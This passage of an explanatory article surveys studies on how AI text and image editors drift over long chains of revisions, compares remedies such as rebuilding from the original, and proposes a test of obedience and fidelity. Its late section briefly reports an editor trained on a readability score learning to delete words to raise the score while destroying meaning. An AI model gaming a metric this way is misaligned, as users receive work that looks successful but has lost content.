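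An agent built on a strong model can therefore turn "shorter" into a target word count, use ordinary code to count the words, and expect the model to reach the target. If a weaker model repeats a draft, the agent should try something else, such as choosing a particular paragraph to cut. Reaching the target doesn't show that the text is still good, though. The checker tested for required phrases but not for other facts, so a successful draft could have lost some of those facts.

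In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) studied vaguer feedback. Four models each worked on 50 scientific ideas, 50 coding problems and 50 hard maths problems. After the first answer, the model saw only its previous output and one short instruction, which stayed the same for the remaining 11 turns. The instruction was either vague ("improve it", "make it better" or "refine it") or specific, such as "make this idea more novel and surprising" or a request to elaborate on each step of a solution.

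The instruction made a large difference in maths. These are approximate results for Llama 3.1 8B after 12 turns:

| Repeated instruction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Elaborate on each step | 82% |
| "Make it better" | 44% |
| "Improve it" | 34% |
| Give an alternative method | at most 22% |
| "Refine it" | at most 16% |

Asking for an alternative method did worse than "make it better", so a specific request didn't always beat a vague one. The three vague phrases also gave different results, though they mean nearly the same thing.

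The coding results were much worse. Pass rates for the stronger models peaked on the first turn and often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. With vague prompts, Claude Sonnet 4's code grew more than fortyfold. The study's design probably made the results worse because, unlike in a normal chat, the model no longer saw the original problem and could easily drop one of its requirements.

"More novel" is a relative correction, so those runs come closest to what happens when a person keeps saying "more formal". The ideas scored higher for originality in the early turns but became less feasible over time. A text that keeps getting more formal could similarly lose clarity, though Javaji and colleagues didn't test this. "More practical" worked better, and by the eighth turn models such as Claude produced ideas with near-perfect scores for clarity and feasibility.

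Repeated revision can also settle on a stable text. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. Every prompt asked for clearer and more concise writing and told the model to preserve all claims, methods, results and numbers. With randomness turned off, the edit distance between successive versions (the number of single-character changes divided by the length of the longer version) fell from 5.9 percent in the first revision to 0.03 percent in the tenth. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average.

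With the default randomness, the average change in round t followed the curve

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 · e^(−0.923t) + 0.007.

The first term shrinks by about 60 percent each round. The second means the model keeps changing about 0.7 percent of the text however long it continues. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping when changes stay small. They counted a text as settled once two revisions in a row had each changed less than 2 percent of the characters and altered the word count by less than 3 percent.

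Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared versions of ten abstracts. It rated the final version best every time and detected no loss of meaning. This result is encouraging but limited, because the texts were few and short and there was only one automatic judge.

The results of these studies seem to conflict on whether repeated revision helps. Wu and colleagues saw texts improve and stop changing, Javaji and colleagues saw code grow longer and fail, and Jiang and colleagues saw weaker models settle on drafts that were still wrong. Much of the difference probably comes from what the models were told. GPT-5.5 received a full list of things to preserve in every round, whereas the coding models had only their last output and a phrase like "improve it". GPT-5.5 is also newer, and the abstracts it revised were already polished.

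If the person says "improve this" and nothing changes, the text may be as good as the model can make it, but an unchanged text after "shorter" is a failure, because the person is asking for a further cut each time. Five cuts of 25 percent take a 2,000-word report down to about 475 words. This shrinking has no natural stopping point, so the agent has to watch for the soft limit described earlier.

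Repeated edits can also settle on a text that no longer says what its author meant. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that revised arguments for 11 rounds to make them more appropriate. Each edit stayed close to its input, but the meaning drifted, and the arguments became generically appropriate and less faithful to what their authors had intended. Wu and colleagues' stopping rule can't detect this, because it compares each version only with the one before.

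The direction of drift may depend on the model's habits. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette, 2025) found that three models asked to suggest improvements to documents tended to add and elaborate, while human editors more often deleted and simplified. An agent that tends to add text could undo some of an earlier "shorter" while carrying out "more formal". It should therefore check the length after every later edit, not just after commands about length.

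### Long chains of image edits

Image editors often redraw the whole picture for every command, so even a request to change a hat can alter the sky. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested editors on 100 chains of eight edits. After each edit, an AI judge gave two scores from 0 to 10. It scored obedience by checking how well the change from the previous image matched the latest command. It scored consistency by comparing the current image with the first one, taking into account all the commands so far. If either score fell below 6, every later score in that chain counted as 0.

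A separate test used 50 four-turn chains, each starting with a full command followed by brief ones. In one chain, the later commands kept lengthening the stems of some flowers. Of the tests here, this one is the closest to someone saying "a bit more" about an image.

| Editor | Obedience, turn 1 to turn 8 | Consistency, turn 1 to turn 8 | Obedience with brief commands, turn 1 to turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
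| Nano Banana Pro | 9.8 to 8.8 | 9.8 to 7.5 | 9.7 to 6.4 |
| GPT Image 2 | 9.0 to 7.1 | 8.7 to 5.8 | 9.9 to 7.7 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.7 to 6.4 | 9.6 to 4.5 | 9.6 to 6.7 |
| Qwen-Image-MTEdit | 9.7 to 7.5 | 9.5 to 6.4 | 9.6 to 7.5 |

Chen and colleagues developed the last editor in the table. The rule about failed chains makes the scores fall more steeply than the images alone would, but it affects both scores equally. With full commands, all four editors ended with lower scores for consistency than for obedience, so they were still carrying out much of the latest command while changing the rest of the picture.

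With brief commands, the pattern reversed, and by the fourth turn all four editors scored lower for obedience than for consistency. Nano Banana Pro scored 6.4 for obedience, compared with 9.5 on the fourth full command. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the judge had more context in the brief test. By the second turn, an open model called BAGEL was mostly keeping the picture and failing to make the change. Its obedience score had fallen to 3.3, while its consistency score was still 7.0.

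Chains of ten edits show similar damage. In *ACEdit*, Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) built 252 such chains on real photographs. Each chain included at least one object that no command mentioned, so any change to it was a mistake. In other sequences, where most commands were "keep the image as is", the standard FLUX.2 Klein editor still lost detail and shifted the colours. This fits the earlier finding that simply running an editor damages the image.

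Dorfman and colleagues reduced the damage by changing how they trained the editor. During training, it made ten edits in a row, each on its previous output. A second model, the teacher, guided it towards better results, but worked from the original photograph and a single instruction combining all the commands so far. After ten edits, an AI judge rated how well the trained editor had preserved everything else at 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.03 for the standard version. The two followed the commands about equally well, scoring 3.38 and 3.31 respectively.

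Edits that repeatedly replaced both the subject and the background did little damage. Dorfman and colleagues think this is because such edits create new content, while other edits have to preserve old details through every turn. A photograph that should stay nearly the same is therefore a harder test than one that changes completely.

Drift can be hard to see because the result still looks realistic. *Agent Banana* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that regions meant to stay the same gradually moved towards the textures and style the generator tends to produce, even when each turn looked convincing. A wool blanket might slowly turn into the kind the generator usually draws.

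An automatic check can also miss this drift. Ye and colleagues measured how closely each image's background matched the previous one, in sessions of only three turns. For several editors, the match improved as the turns went on. They hypothesize that an image already redrawn in the generator's style changes less when the generator redraws it again. If so, the background resembles its previous version more and more while staying unfaithful to the original photograph, much as a text can settle far from where it began.

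### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Works best against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild from the original with all corrections combined | compounding losses | parts the person already liked may come out differently |
| Edit only the named part | compounding losses | seams, and no help with commands that affect everything |
| Keep an explicit statement of the goal | misread commands | a mistake in the statement affects every later turn |
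| Compare with the original at intervals | losses that nobody has noticed | extra checks, and damage between them |
| Ask the person | a shifting standard | the person's time and attention |

*Rebuilding* combines the commands so far into one instruction and applies it to the original in a single edit. If each rewrite damages 2 percent of a report, ten successive rewrites leave about 82 percent intact, while rebuilding after the tenth command leaves 98 percent. The 98 percent figure is optimistic, because a combined instruction is harder to follow than a small one.

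The agent also can't just list the old commands in the combined instruction, because a relative correction loses its meaning without the version it referred to. If "shorter" took a report from 2,000 words to 1,500, and "a bit shorter" then took it to 1,300, the combined instruction should ask for about 1,300 words. For an image, "add a hat" and "make it red" become "add a red hat". The agent also has to include any edits the person made by hand.

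Dorfman and colleagues' work supports rebuilding only indirectly, because they used the combined instructions only during training. But the original clearly mattered there. When the teacher received only the previous output and the latest command, the preservation rating fell from 3.85 to 2.28, which was worse than with no extra training.

When the editor itself could see the original photograph, its preservation score rose to 4.08, but its score for following instructions fell from 3.38 to 2.80. It undid earlier edits, so a stool that had turned yellow at turn 3 was blue again by turn 6. An agent that gives an editor the original should therefore also give it every correction that still applies.

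Dao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SteerFlow*, make this trade-off adjustable. Their image editor works in many small steps, and at each step it mixes the direction that would recreate the source image with the direction that would make the edit:

V = V_source + α · (V_edit − V_source).

The editor reproduces the source when α = 0 and edits freely when α = 1. A low α protects the image but weakens the requested change. A fixed α weakens the edit at every step, so Dao and colleagues vary it, staying closer to the source in the early steps.

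Editing only the part the user named leaves the rest unchanged, provided ordinary code copies the rest. If ten edits each rewrite a different tenth of a report and damage 2 percent of that tenth, 98 percent of the whole survives. But a correction such as "more formal" applies to the whole text, and a local change may require changes elsewhere. If the agent moves a meeting from Wednesday to Tuesday in one paragraph, a later reference to "the day after, Thursday" becomes wrong.

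Ye and colleagues' editor crops the part of a photograph that needs changing, edits it and blends it back in. On their test of 96 three-turn sessions, it scored 0.84 on a measure of background similarity, compared with 0.72 for Nano Banana Pro. But it scored lower for following instructions, at 0.85 compared with 0.91.

Giving a language model editing tools doesn't guarantee that it will make small edits. When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools to read files, write files and run code, the models lost an average of 6 points more over 20 edits than without tools. They tended to write out files instead of changing them with code. However, the tasks needed changes throughout a document, so the result is weak evidence about fixing one paragraph.

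*An explicit statement of the goal* might read "About 1,300 words, formal, keep every figure and the two safety warnings". The agent updates it after each command and includes it with every edit. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They added a step that rewrites a user's vague messages as explicit instructions, which considerably reduced the losses in long conversations across several models. The rewriting step can also misread the user, so the agent should let the user see and correct the statement.

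A general instruction to preserve something has a limited effect. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models rewrote 300 personal stories. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes smaller, but mostly in the same direction as without the request. The request was better at stopping the models from adding dramatic phrases than from removing contractions and first-person words. Listing specific features to keep, such as contractions, and counting them with code may therefore work better.

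*Comparing with the original* works only if someone does it often enough. If each edit damages a share e and the person can accept a total loss of L, the longest safe gap between checks is

k = ln(1 − L) / ln(1 − e).

With e = 2 percent and L = 5 percent, k is 2.5, so the agent should check after every second edit. If each edit damages only 0.5 percent, checking every ten edits is enough. The comparison has to ignore changes the person asked for, so the agent needs an accurate record of them. When a check finds damage, the agent can copy the lost content back from the saved original.

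*Asking* is the only remedy that can settle whether the person's standard has shifted in a way they would regret. When it asks, the agent should show them what they can't easily remember. After four "shorter" commands, it could say, "The report has gone from 2,000 words to about 630, and the budget table is gone. Is that what you want?" For an image, it can show the original next to the current version. Asking after every command would quickly become annoying, so the agent should wait until the third or fourth command in one direction, or until the next change would remove something important.

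For most text and images, it makes sense for an agent to keep a statement of the goal throughout, edit only the part the user named when the change is local, and rebuild from the original when a command affects the whole work. No study above compares these remedies on the same chains of relative corrections, so developers should test them on their own tasks.

### Testing obedience and fidelity together

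An agent that ignores every command preserves the original perfectly, and an agent that writes a new text each time can obey every command. A useful test therefore needs one score for *obedience* to the latest command and another for *fidelity* to the start:

1. Choose at least 20 documents or images. For each one, list facts or objects that should survive every command in the chain.
2. Write chains of ten commands. Include relative corrections such as "shorter" and "a bit more", at least one reversal, and one or two commands to leave everything as it is.
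3. After each turn, compare the new version with the previous one to score obedience. The right quantity should move in the right direction, and "a bit" should move it less than a plain command.
4. Compare the new version with the original to score fidelity, as the share of listed items that are still intact.
5. Run two comparisons: an agent that does nothing, and a single edit of the original with all the commands combined. If the single edit does just as badly, the commands are hard in themselves, and the chain isn't to blame.
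6. Plot both scores for every turn. Don't stop at the first failure, because some agents recover.

Here is an invented example for a report with 40 essential facts:

| Turn | Command | Words | Obeyed? | Facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2,000 | – | 40 |
| 1 | "shorter" | 1,500 | yes | 39 |
| 2 | "a bit shorter" | 1,300 | yes | 38 |
| 3 | "more formal" | 1,380 | yes | 36 |
| 4 | "leave it as it is" | 1,350 | no | 35 |

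The report has lost an eighth of its essential facts compared with the original, but comparing neighbouring versions would raise little concern because each version keeps at least 94 percent of the facts in the one before it. The last row is especially useful because any change after "leave it as it is" is a fault.

The fidelity score should depend on content, since a model can easily satisfy a simpler measure. *RLDE* (2026) describes how training a text editor on a readability score alone teaches it to delete words and clauses, which raises the score but destroys the meaning. Using word count to judge the response to "shorter" has the same weakness. For images, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) suggests asking the editor to restore the original at the end of a chain of edits. This test exposes changes to people and objects that built up unnoticed, though in real use a saved copy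 would be a better way to restore the original.

The shapes of the two curves help identify the cause. If obedience stays high while fidelity falls a little each turn, losses are compounding, and the developer should try local edits or rebuilding. If obedience drops at one turn and stays low, the agent has probably misread a command and built on the mistake. If fidelity stays near 100 percent while obedience falls, the agent is preserving too much of the original or not responding to small requests.

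The test can't detect a shifting standard, because its commands are written in advance. To detect one, the developer needs real users who choose their own commands. At the end of a session, and again the next day, the developer can show them the original, halfway and final versions in random order and ask which they prefer.
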